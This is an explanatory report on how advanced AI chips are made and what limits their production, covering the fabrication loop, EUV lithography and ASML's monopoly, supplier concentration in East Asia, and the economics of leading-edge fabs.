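# Semiconductor fabrication bottlenecks and whether advanced chip production can scale without new paradigms

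## What does it take to make an advanced chip?

Semiconductor fabrication is the manufacture of integrated circuits, or chips, on thin discs of silicon. A chip holds electronic circuits on one small piece of semiconductor, a material that conducts electricity better than rubber but worse than copper. The basic part of these circuits is the transistor, an electronic switch with no moving parts. Logic chips perform calculations, and memory chips store data. The most common kind of working memory is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as a tiny electric charge.

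The processors that train and run AI models are among the hardest chips to make. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of them, but none owns a factory that could make them. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies in factories called fabs. The research organisation Epoch AI reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that a single foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips.

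Nvidia's Blackwell, its main AI processor until it began shipping Rubin in 2026, is a convenient chip to follow through a fab. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors (Peddie, *First made-in-USA Blackwell rolls out*), and TSMC makes it with a process called 4NP.

### From blank wafer to working circuits

Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie in *How AI Chips Are Made*. The designer then sends the foundry files that describe the chip's physical layout, and mask makers turn those files into photomasks. A photomask (also called a mask or reticle) is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, somewhat like a stencil. Light spreads and bends on its way to the silicon, so engineers deliberately distort the pattern on the mask to make the printed one come out right.

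The other starting material is the wafer. Suppliers grow a cylindrical crystal of very pure silicon, slice it, and polish the slices until they are extremely smooth. Advanced fabs use wafers 300 mm across and process them whole, so one pass through a machine works on every chip on the wafer, and on trillions of transistors. A wafer can hold thousands of small, simple chips or a few dozen large processors.

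The work itself is a loop. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, sets out most of it for ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced printing machines, and Grunewald and Phenicie add the cleaning and polishing:

1. A deposition tool lays a thin film of insulating, conducting or semiconducting material over the whole wafer.
2. A coating tool spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, on top of the film.
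3. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through the mask or off it, and the machine's optics shrink the pattern and focus it on the resist. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy, until copies cover the disc.
4. A developing tool washes away part of the resist. In positive resist, the more common sort, light makes the exposed areas soluble, so those areas go. Negative resist hardens where light strikes it.
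5. An etching tool eats away the film wherever the resist no longer covers it, using either gases or a chemical bath.
6. On some layers an implanter fires charged atoms into the exposed silicon. Pure silicon is neither a good conductor nor a good insulator, and these added atoms (dopants) change how well chosen patches conduct. Without them there would be no transistors.
7. The leftover resist comes off, and chemicals, plasma or sound waves clean the wafer.
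8. A polishing tool grinds away excess material with a chemical slurry, which leaves a flat surface for the next layer.

The wafer then goes through these steps again. *How are microchips made?*, by the Belgian chip research centre imec, explains that the early passes build the transistors and the later ones build the metal wiring that connects them. According to ASML's *How microchips are made*, a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, each of which must line up with the ones below to within nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Fabs print the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), at a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and the coarser ones with deep ultraviolet light (DUV), which has a longer wavelength and comes from older, cheaper machines.

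Estimates of the total number of steps vary. *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* (2021), from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, gives up to 1,400 for the wafer alone. Li writes of thousands of steps, and *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Tom's Hardware, June 2026) gives "some 5,000". These sources don't share a definition of a step. Some of the gap probably comes from whether a wash or a measurement counts as one, and some from newer processes being longer. It is safe to say that any advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps.

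In a process that long, small mistakes can lower the yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A single speck of dust in the wrong place can ruin a chip. Most chipmakers therefore use cleanrooms where, according to ASML, a cubic metre of air contains at most ten particles between 100 and 200 nm across and none larger. A clean, modern hospital has about 10,000 dust particles in the same volume. Robots carry the wafers between machines, and inspection tools check them along the way because a defect is much cheaper to find at step 200 than at step 1,200.

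### Why it takes months

A wafer's cycle time is the time it takes to get through the whole sequence. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026), a paper on scheduling work in fabs, divides it into processing, waiting and transport. The Semiconductor Industry Association's figures from 2021 are about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, rightly cautions that these figures do not measure the fabs of 2026. Still, a large improvement since 2021 would be surprising, because newer processes have, if anything, more steps.

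At the longest of those cycle times and the association's highest step count, a wafer completes about ten steps a day, or one every two and a half hours. Wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting, according to an article on cycle time at the engineering site EmbeddedRelated. This is partly because some machines treat wafers in batches while a lithography machine exposes them one by one, so a group of 25 may wait until each has been exposed. Atsuyoshi Koike, who runs the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus, thinks that handling wafers singly at every step would shorten the cycle considerably. It would also use the tools less efficiently, and Tom's Hardware sees no sign that TSMC plans to do it. The reason is presumably cost, since an idle machine loses more money than an idle wafer.

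Packaging and testing add about six weeks, which brings the total from order to delivery to as much as 26 weeks, even when the foundry has spare machines and ready masks. A new chip takes longer because the fab needs around 24 weeks to tune the process and raise yield and volume. Building a new fab would add more time.

### Test, cut and package

After a wafer is finished, test equipment probes each chip while it is still on the wafer, a stage called wafer sort, so that manufacturers don't spend money packaging defective chips. A diamond saw then cuts the wafer into separate rectangles, or dies. For most of the industry's history, the remaining work was fairly simple. Manufacturers put each die in a protective case and added connectors.

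An AI processor needs much more, because it can calculate only as fast as data arrives from memory. Chipmakers have therefore moved the memory inside the package. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies connected by copper running vertically through the silicon. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* compares the current standard, HBM4, with an ordinary memory module on a circuit board. The module has 64 data lines. One HBM4 stack, which fits up to 16 dies into a height of 775 micrometres, has 2,048 lines, each about as fast as one of the module's, and can move about 40 times as much data. A circuit board cannot carry that many lines to a processor because its wires are too wide and too far apart.

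TSMC's solution is a packaging process named CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The logic die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that contains only dense, short wiring. Nvidia's older H100 has six stacks around the processor, and Blackwell joins two logic dies in one package. A substrate under the interposer connects its very fine wiring to the much coarser wiring of a circuit board, and a metal lid on top carries heat away. The finished package then goes through tests, including "burn-in" at extreme temperatures and voltages.

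These tests look for manufacturing defects in each unit. Wang distinguishes them from tests of whether the design itself works, which engineers determine by running real software on early samples across the full range of voltages and temperatures.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) separately tracks the three main ingredients of an AI chip, which are logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the packaging that joins them. TSMC makes the logic wafers and does the packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM in their own fabs, using the same basic loop of depositing, printing and etching. A shortage of any one ingredient holds up the finished chip. The location of the plants can also delay it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S.* reports that when the two companies celebrated that wafer in Arizona in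 October 2025, its chips still had to go to Taiwan for completion.

### Why "3 nm" is not a length

A node is a named generation of manufacturing process. TSMC's recent nodes include N5, N3 and N2, which the press usually calls 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm. Each comes in variants. For example, Nvidia is moving from 4NP for Blackwell to 3NP for Rubin, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*.

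Process names such as "3 nm" no longer measure any part of the transistor. Decades ago, the number roughly matched the length of the transistor's gate, the part that turns the current on and off. Today, neighbouring transistors in a "3 nm" process sit tens of nanometres apart. The A in TSMC's A16 stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so the name reads as 1.6 nm. But Tom's Hardware describes A16 as essentially N2P, a variant of the 2 nm process, with the power supply wiring moved to the back of the wafer. That change may benefit the chip, but it does not make the transistors a fifth smaller, as the name implies.

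A lower number means that the process is newer than the same company's previous one, and usually that it fits more transistors into a given area or uses less power. "Leading edge" means the newest one or two nodes in volume production, which at TSMC in late 2026 are N3 and N2. Blackwell uses neither. Phones and PCs took most of the early N3 output, and the main families of AI processor have only been moving to it during 2026.

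### Two different limits

Whether advanced chip production can keep scaling is really two questions, and arguments about it often slide from one to the other.

One limit is on output, meaning how many advanced chips the world can make in a year. In June 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that the company would need a long time to catch up with its customers' demand (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time before …'*). TSMC already knew how to make the chips its customers wanted, but it could not make enough of them.

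The other concerns the chips themselves. A limit on improvement is a ceiling on how much better or cheaper each new generation can be. Arithmetic precision gives a simple example. Over the past decade designers gained a lot of speed by having AI chips work with shorter, less exact numbers, and halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the work a chip can do. The common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room left below that. No quantity of new fabs would bring that source of progress back. (This ceiling belongs to chip design. Whether the transistor faces one of its own is a harder matter.)

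Either limit could apply without the other. If chip technology stopped improving, the industry could still build identical fabs for decades. It could also develop a much better transistor that only one factory is able to make. But for anyone who wants more computing power, better chips and more chips are partial substitutes, and the pace of recent growth has depended on both.

In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI puts growth closer to sixfold in 2023, during the first rush after ChatGPT. The data hint at a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. The estimate counts sales, and buyers can't get all the chips they want, so demand must be higher.

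Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year over the long run. If that rate holds for the chips now on sale, the number of chips made each year must also grow about 1.6-fold annually for computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year. After four years, that means making roughly six times as many chips annually. If performance per chip stopped improving, it would take 39 times as many. Even the sixfold figure somewhat understates how much silicon production must grow, because part of the gain per chip comes from putting more silicon in each package.

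### What counts as a new paradigm

Some people expect one or both of these limits to hold back chip production unless a new way of making chips arrives. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as a new paradigm. The industry changes its methods all the time, so if every change counted, chipmaking would always have needed new paradigms and the claim would be empty. A more useful definition includes only changes that replace a core step of present manufacturing, or the silicon transistor itself, rather than refining it. Pressing a pattern into the resist with a physical stamp would qualify, because it would replace the step of projecting an image. A switch made of carbon nanotubes would also qualify.

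Three developments fall close to the line.

High-NA EUV is a newer version of the EUV machine. Its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect, is 0.55 instead of 0.33, which lets it print finer detail. The machine is very expensive, but it is a refinement by the definition above because it uses the same light and still projects a mask onto resist.

Stacked transistors are harder to classify. The two complementary types of transistor in a logic circuit now sit side by side, and chipmakers plan to build one on top of the other. This changes the device so much that an engineer working on it might fairly object to calling it a "refinement". But the switch is still silicon, and the fab still makes it by depositing, printing and etching, so it counts as conventional here. Stacking would mostly improve chips by fitting more transistors into the same area.

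A new light source matters more for output. Each EUV machine now makes its own light, and several groups want to replace the built-in source with a more powerful one, such as a particle accelerator that feeds many machines at once. If the accelerator delivers the same 13.5 nm light to existing machines, the rest of the printing step stays the same. A source with a much shorter wavelength would be a new paradigm, because present EUV mirrors reflect only a narrow band around 13.5 nm. The optics would have to be replaced, and probably the masks and resists too.

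## How does EUV lithography work, and why does one company make all the machines?

Chipmakers put up with the difficulties of 13.5 nm light because wavelength largely determines how fine a pattern a machine can print. Engineers call the rule the Rayleigh criterion, and ASML's *Strategic report*, from its annual report for 2025, uses it to explain 40 years of shrinking features:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

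In a pattern of equal lines and gaps, the half-pitch is the width of one line. The numerical aperture (NA) is the sine of the angle between the edge of the light cone and its axis, multiplied by the refractive index of whatever lies between the optics and the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else that affects sharpness, such as the angle of illumination and the quality of the resist, and a lower value is better.

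| Machine | Calculation | Smallest half-pitch |
|---|---|---|
| DUV with water (immersion) | 0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 | about 40 nm |
| Low-NA EUV | 0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 | about 13 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.55 | about 8 nm |

The wavelength of EUV light is 14 times shorter than that of DUV, but a low-NA EUV machine prints features only about three times finer, mostly because its numerical aperture (NA) is smaller. Immersion DUV machines keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, and the water's refractive index raises NA above 1. EUV machines work in a vacuum, where NA cannot exceed 1, and they must form the image with mirrors, which makes it hard to achieve a wide cone of light.

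Engineers also can't keep lowering k1. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova, 2026) gives its physical limit as 0.25. Fine parallel lines on a mask split the light into separate beams, and finer lines spread those beams at wider angles. The optics must capture at least two beams to form an image. At k1 = 0.25, two beams just fit, at opposite edges of the optics.

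Even at that limit, an immersion machine could not print features finer than 36 nm in one exposure. For finer features, fabs need multipatterning, which builds one layer from several coarser exposures or from extra deposition and etch steps. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a history for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an ASML estimate that a 7 nm chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV.

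### From tin droplet to wafer

No lamp produces enough light at 13.5 nm, so each machine makes its own by vaporising tin. A generator fires droplets of molten tin, each about 30 micrometres across, into a vacuum chamber at a rate of 50,000 a second. A carbon dioxide laser hits every droplet twice in flight. The first pulse flattens it, and the second, much stronger one turns it into a plasma about 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun, according to Hofman (2022), in *Making EUV*, ASML's own account of the technology. (Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a 2026 interview with the founder of SemiAnalysis, describes three pulses, which probably reflects newer machines.)

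Tin is a good choice because its atoms lose several electrons in the plasma and then emit strongly near 13.5 nm as the remaining electrons drop to lower energy levels. *Characterization of 1- and 2-μm-wavelength laser-produced microdroplet-tin plasma for generating extreme-ultraviolet light* (2020) notes that the machine's mirrors can carry only a band about 2% wide around that wavelength. The rest of the plasma's light is useless for printing.

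A large curved mirror called the collector gathers the light and focuses it into the rest of the machine. It sits close to the exploding droplets, so tin slowly builds up and dulls its surface, and fabs have to replace the mirror from time to time.

Air absorbs EUV light, so the whole path from plasma to wafer is in a vacuum. Because many materials give off gas in a vacuum, ASML had to reconsider which materials it used and how it cleaned the parts. Glass also absorbs EUV light, which rules out lenses.

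Mirrors are a difficult substitute because a single polished surface reflects hardly any EUV light that arrives nearly head-on. EUV mirrors therefore carry a stack of 40 to 50 pairs of layers, alternately molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary between layers reflects a little light, and because each pair is about 7 nm thick, or half a wavelength, the reflections leave in step and add up to about 70% of the incoming light. The surfaces must also be extremely smooth. According to Hacker's *How ASML took over the world*, if such a mirror were as large as Germany, its imperfections would measure millimetres.

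Each mirror in an EUV machine reflects 70% of the light that hits it, so after eleven reflections only about 2% of the light leaving the collector reaches the wafer (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02). Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, counts four mirrors in the illuminator, which shapes the beam and directs it at the mask, and six in the projection optics, which form the image on the wafer. The mask is also a mirror and adds the eleventh reflection. Shintake's own estimate is 1.3%, because he assumes 65% per mirror and leaves out the mask.

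Because the losses compound from mirror to mirror, raising the reflectivity from 70% to 72% would deliver over a third more light. Without better mirrors, the only way to get more light to the wafer is to generate more, which takes a lot of electricity. Shintake puts the light source's power use alone at roughly one megawatt, but the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering gives only several hundred kilowatts for a whole machine.

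The mask is a flat mirror with the same layered structure, and the circuit pattern on top is made of a material that absorbs EUV light. Light strikes the mask about six degrees from vertical so that the reflected beam doesn't overlap the incoming one. Even a microscopic defect in the mask can ruin the pattern. Harry Levinson, an independent lithography expert, told Semiconductor Engineering that an unpatterned mask blank costs about $100,000, mostly because so many come out flawed.

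The projection mirrors then shrink the image fourfold and focus it on the wafer. They print an area of up to 26 by 33 mm, called the exposure field, but light only a narrow strip of it at a time. To cover the rest, one stage moves the mask through the beam while another moves the wafer in the opposite direction. Patel puts their acceleration at around nine times that of gravity. While one wafer is being exposed, the machine measures the surface height of the next on a second table, so that the light source doesn't sit idle. Hacker counts this two-table design, which ASML first used in its DUV machines, among the main reasons for the company's rise.

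An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and has 100,000 parts, 3,000 cables, 40,000 bolts and two kilometres of hose, according to VerWey. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, ships it in 40 containers, and reassembles it in the customer's fab. Patel says the reassembly and testing take many months.

### Overlay

A lithography machine must print fine lines and also align each layer of the chip with the layers below it. Engineers call this alignment overlay. For example, one layer might contain metal wires and the next the holes for vertical connections between wires. If a hole is slightly out of place, the connection touches only part of its wire, or it touches the neighbouring wire and causes a short circuit.

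Patel puts the tolerance at about 3 nm, nearly a quarter of the width of a 13 nm line. The lines also vary in width. ASML combines the two problems in a measure called edge placement error, the distance between where a feature's edge should be and where it is.

Many things contribute to overlay error, so each must stay well below 3 nm. Independent random errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so nine sources of 1 nm each would use up the whole allowance. Heat alone could exceed it. Silicon expands by about 2.6 millionths per degree, so a 300 mm wafer grows by almost 800 nm if it warms by one degree. The machine can stay within the allowance only because it measures every wafer and corrects the exposure as it goes. According to ASML, lithography is the only chipmaking step where a fab can make such corrections chip by chip.

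### What High-NA changes in the optics

The wider cone of light in a High-NA machine causes problems at the mask. When optics shrink an image fourfold, the NA at the mask is a quarter of the NA at the wafer. In a low-NA machine, the cone at the mask extends 4.7 degrees to each side of its axis. The axis is tilted six degrees from the vertical, so the incoming and outgoing cones just clear each other. At a High-NA machine's NA of 0.55, each cone would extend 7.9 degrees to each side, and the incoming and outgoing cones would overlap. Some rays would also strike the mask at almost 14 degrees from the vertical, above the limit of about 11 degrees that Es'kin and colleagues give for molybdenum-silicon coatings.

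Engineers solved this with anamorphic optics, which shrink the image fourfold in one direction and eightfold in the other. Designers stretch the pattern on the mask to compensate. In the eightfold direction, the cone of light extends only 3.9 degrees, which fits within the 5.4-degree tilt that *The refined EUV mask model* (2019) uses for High-NA.

The drawback is that a mask of the same size now covers only half the area on the wafer, about 26 by 16.5 mm. A larger processor needs two exposures joined edge to edge, or a design split into smaller dies. The depth of focus, the range of heights at which the image stays sharp, also shrinks, because it is roughly proportional to the wavelength divided by the square of NA. Es'kin and colleagues calculate that it shrinks by a factor of 2.94, so the wafer has to be flatter and the resist thinner.

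The numerical aperture of 0.55 was a compromise. *Design of an all-facet illuminator for high NA EUV lithography exposure tool* (2025) reports that designs at 0.50 could print only a quarter of the field at once, while designs at 0.60 let too little light through. Higher apertures tend to require more reflections. One proposal in *High-NA In-Line Projector for EUV Lithography* (2025) reaches 0.7 with twelve reflections in the projection optics, which alone would leave 1.4% of the light.

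A high-NA machine costs about €350 million, compared with €170 million to €200 million for a low-NA machine, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*. ASML is the only company that makes either.

### Three decades of development

EUV lithography began in Japan and the United States, rather than at ASML in Europe. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, started work on it in 1984. When he presented his first images in 1986, his audience doubted that they were real. That year a team at Bell Laboratories asked the US government to support the idea, and the reviewers replied that nobody would ever need features as small as 100 nm on a silicon chip. The technique was then called soft X-ray lithography. VerWey recounts that its supporters renamed it "extreme ultraviolet" in 1993, partly because X-ray lithography had a reputation for not working, while deep ultraviolet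 lithography did work.

Laboratories of the US Department of Energy did much of the early American research, until budget cuts ended their programme in the mid-1990s. Intel then had to decide whether to fund the research. *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a piece from the international optics society SPIE, describes Andy Grove, who ran Intel, angrily pounding the table at the proposal. He agreed because his colleague Gordon Moore saw no alternative.

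In 1997 an Intel-led group of companies formed a consortium, EUV LLC, which contracted with the Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories. The work was planned for three years but took six (Gwyn and Wurm, 2008, *EUV LLC*). The partners committed $250 million to EUV, although in 1997 an industry task force ranked it fourth among the candidates to replace DUV, behind methods based on X-rays, electrons and ions.

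The consortium produced a working prototype, and its membership rules helped determine who would sell the finished machine. Nikon and Canon led the world in lithography at the time, but the US government would not let the consortium license its technology to Japanese toolmakers. The consortium's former head later wrote that this prevented real competition in EUV from developing. ASML had started a smaller European programme with the German optics company Zeiss, and in 1999 it joined the consortium with Intel's backing. In return, it promised to build an American factory and buy 55% of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers. According to Hacker, nobody enforced the promise about components. In 2001 ASML bought the lithography business of Silicon Valley Group, the last American maker of lithography machines.

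Exclusion from the EUV consortium surely hurt Nikon and Canon, but it was one of several handicaps. Hacker argues that they would probably still dominate the industry if ASML had stayed out of the consortium, which seems too strong because, by Hacker's own account, ASML overtook them with DUV. Nikon spent years on machines with a 157 nm wavelength, which needed lenses made of a brittle crystal, while ASML kept the 193 nm light and added water. By 2005 ASML had more than half the market. Both Japanese companies had also divided their efforts. Canon worked on X-rays until 2001 and Nikon on electron beams until 2005, although both also had EUV programmes and the Japanese government supported the field. According to VerWey, Canon withdrew from EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011.

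ASML itself barely managed to continue. It shipped prototypes in 2006 and a pre-production machine in 2010, by which time the price had risen to $120 million from the $15 million to $20 million suppliers quoted in 2001. Then it ran short of cash. In 2012 its three biggest customers agreed to help fund it. Intel committed $4 billion and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each, and together they received 23% of the company. ASML also agreed to buy Cymer, a San Diego developer of light sources, for $2.5 billion, and completed the purchase in 2013. ASML says it bought Cymer to accelerate EUV.

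The light source was the main remaining obstacle. Without enough power, a machine prints too few wafers to pay for itself, and ASML kept missing its own targets. Jos Benschop, who had started the company's EUV programme in 1997, told Hofman that customers at one conference "practically crucified us." The team eventually reached 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour. Customers began ordering production machines in batches in 2016, although Benschop had once predicted volume production for 2006. The first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019.

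EUV was delayed partly by technical problems and partly because chipmakers could wait for it. Immersion and multipatterning kept DUV useful for far longer than the industry had expected. A newcomer today would not have that much time, since its customers already own EUV machines that work.

### Why a rival cannot simply buy the parts

ASML has 5,100 suppliers, which provide about 80% of the materials in its machines. At first glance, it seems that a competitor with enough money could imitate ASML by placing the same orders.

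A rival could not buy the same optics, because Zeiss's semiconductor division has an exclusive arrangement with ASML, which owns 24.9% of the division. The two companies depend on each other. Zeiss's division is ASML's only supplier of mirrors and lenses, and ASML warns its shareholders that if Zeiss stopped supplying it for long, ASML "would effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business.

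The light source is almost as hard to obtain. ASML owns Cymer, and the drive lasers come from Trumpf, a German company whose vice-chairman has described Trumpf and ASML as "virtually merged". *Supply chain geometry*, an anonymous web reference and so a weak source, cites Trumpf as saying that each laser has more than 450,000 parts. The companies that make EUV resists, mask blanks and inspection tools, many of them Japanese, are more accessible. They sell directly to chipmakers and would presumably welcome a second maker of machines.

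A rival would therefore have to develop its own mirrors and light source, and few people know how. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on the EUV optics. They make perhaps a thousand mirrors a year, which is closer to craft than to mass production. ASML reports that engineers with the right expertise are scarce and that other industries don't usually have them, so it trains its own. Much of what they know has never been written down. An ASML engineer once told the founder of a Chinese competitor that he could not copy the machines even with the blueprints. It is the sort of thing an incumbent would say, but there is some evidence for it. Chinese firms have recruited former ASML engineers, and at least one former employee illegally passed on confidential information, yet Hacker sees no sign that any of this narrowed the gap. (China's own EUV programme is the most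 serious attempt to test the claim.)

Some of the knowledge can come only from running the machines in customers' fabs. In the mid-2010s, engineers from ASML and TSMC worked together until a machine could process 500 wafers a day for a month. In the process, they redesigned the droplet generator and the way the laser hits the tin. The new droplets were half the size and produced the same amount of light with much less debris, so the collector lasted longer and the machine stopped less often. A laboratory that exposes a few wafers a week would have struggled to learn this. Chipmakers also needed one or two more nodes to adapt their masks, resists and design software to the machines.

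A newcomer would need a chipmaker to run its early, unreliable machines for years, and every hour such a machine occupied a production line would cost the chipmaker money. Semiconductor Engineering counts only five companies that use EUV in volume production, so the newcomer would have few to ask. These companies might sponsor a competitor if ASML exploited its monopoly, as they once sponsored ASML. But Patel observes that ASML has never raised its prices by more than it improved its machines, so they have little reason to.

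The supplier network that keeps rivals out also makes it hard for ASML to expand. ASML says that Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography machines it can produce, and its managers told Hofman in 2022 that increasing suppliers' output was harder than hiring people or building cleanrooms. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* that the company could meet only about half of demand during the Covid-era chip shortage. In April 2026, ASML's chief executive promised investors that the company would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means".

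## Why is leading-edge production concentrated in so few firms and places?

ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines, and the suppliers of several other things needed to make AI chips have near-monopolies. Most of those suppliers are in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan.

### Who makes what

The most quoted measure of TSMC's position is its share of foundry revenue, which Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) puts at 75%. This figure includes old nodes, where TSMC has many competitors, and leaves out most companies that make chips to their own designs, such as Intel. Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026) uses a broader definition that adds those companies, and forecasts that TSMC's share will reach 44% in 2026. Neither figure measures the leading edge separately, and TSMC's share of AI processors is close to 100%.

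Estimates of each country's share are rougher. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2024 that Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nm in 2022, and South Korea had the other 31%. Intel and TSMC have since added some capacity in the United States. The OECD found that commercial databases disagree even on which nodes Samsung has in production, so such percentages could be quite inaccurate.

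The same companies still supply HBM, but their ranking is changing. SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 64% to 50% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may since have overtaken it. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망* (Kwon, 2026) reports that the investment bank Bernstein, using Korean export statistics, estimates third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix.

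Japanese companies dominate the materials. Three of them sell most of the world's EUV photoresist, according to Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era*. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo had the second-largest share in 2024, with 28% of shipments, according to its *Integrated Report 2024* (2025). Two other Japanese companies, AGC and Hoya, sell nearly all EUV mask blanks, according to QYResearch's *EUV Mask Blanks*. It is unclear which of the two is larger. *Global EUV Mask Blanks Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* gives AGC over 59%, while Digital Today names Hoya as the leader and HOYA's *Review of Operations* describes the company's share as "exceptionally high".

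The insulating film in the substrates under processors comes from Ajinomoto, a food company better known for monosodium glutamate. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that Ajinomoto plans to open a third plant for the film in 2032.

| Product | Largest suppliers | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry chips, all nodes | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6%, SMIC (China) 5% | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
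| Logic below 10 nm | Taiwan 69%, South Korea 31% | Capacity by location, 2022 | Semiconductor Industry Association |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% (both South Korea), Micron (US) 18% | Revenue, Q2 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) 100% | Sole maker, 2026 | Heise |
| EUV photoresist | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu (all Japan), about 90% together | Market share, 2025 | Digital Today |
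| EUV mask blanks | AGC and Hoya (both Japan), about 94% together | Sales, 2024 | QYResearch |
| Packaging film | Ajinomoto (Japan), over 95% | Market share, as reported in 2026 | TrendForce |

### From more than twenty firms to three

In 2001, more than twenty companies made logic chips at 130 nm, then the newest node. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete at the leading edge, according to Yole Group's *Capacity geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry*.

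The others dropped out over several nodes. Texas Instruments announced in 2007 that it would leave the development of new logic processes to foundries. In 2009 AMD split off its fabs, which became GlobalFoundries. Toshiba, Fujitsu and Panasonic gave up around 2010. In 2014 IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over IBM's chip factories. In 2018 GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7 nm process, and the Taiwanese foundry UMC decided to go no further than 12 nm.

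Most of these companies still make or sell chips. EmbeddedRelated describes two strategies that have worked in the industry. "Mr. Spendwell" builds enormously expensive new fabs, while "Mr. Frugal" buys somewhat outdated ones from other companies. The second strategy can be quite profitable because chips for cars and washing machines rarely need the newest node, but it doesn't produce AI processors.

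When GlobalFoundries withdrew, Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked two experts whether it mattered. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School worried that less competition might slow progress. Paolo Gargini, a former Intel executive, thought two suppliers were sufficient and three were great.

Three companies remain at the leading edge. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third. But TSMC's share of foundry revenue then rose from 73% to 75%, while Samsung's fell from 6.9% to 6.4%. Counterpoint Research says that Samsung must improve its 2 nm yield to win more orders. Several companies can make a 2 nm chip, but far fewer can make millions of them for other companies on time and with few defects.

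### Why the leader stays ahead

The most obvious reason for the exits is the price of a fab. A new one cost about $2 billion around 2000. The personal blog manishklach puts the price today at $20 billion to $28 billion. The blog is a weak source, but TSMC's founder predicted in 2017 that a 3 nm fab would cost at least $20 billion. These figures suggest that the cost doubles about every seven years, which is slower than the four years given by Rock's law, an old industry rule, but still much faster than general inflation.

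The company must also develop the process before it can sell a single wafer, and this costs billions of dollars whether it goes on to make a thousand wafers or a million. Suppose that development costs $10 billion and a fab for 600,000 wafers a year costs $20 billion. Both have to pay for themselves within five years, and each wafer needs another $3,000 of materials, energy and labour. (The numbers are invented, but the orders of magnitude are realistic.)

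| | Large firm | Half the volume, same fab | Half the volume, half-size fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 600,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Development plus fab | $30 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| Fixed cost per wafer | $10,000 | $20,000 | $13,300 |
| Running cost per wafer | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Total per wafer | $13,000 | $23,000 | $16,300 |

A firm that builds the full fab and fills only half of it pays 77% more per wafer than its competitor. If it foresees the problem and builds a smaller fab, it still pays about 25% more, because it cannot develop half a process. (In practice, half a fab also costs more than half as much.)

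The gap between the two firms widens at the next node. If wafers sell for $18,000, the large firm has $45 billion left after five years of running costs, and the firm with the half-size fab has $22.5 billion. Suppose development and fabs then become 50% more expensive. The large firm can cover the $45 billion it needs for the new node. The smaller firm needs $30 billion, so it must raise another $7.5 billion from lenders despite its history of poor returns.

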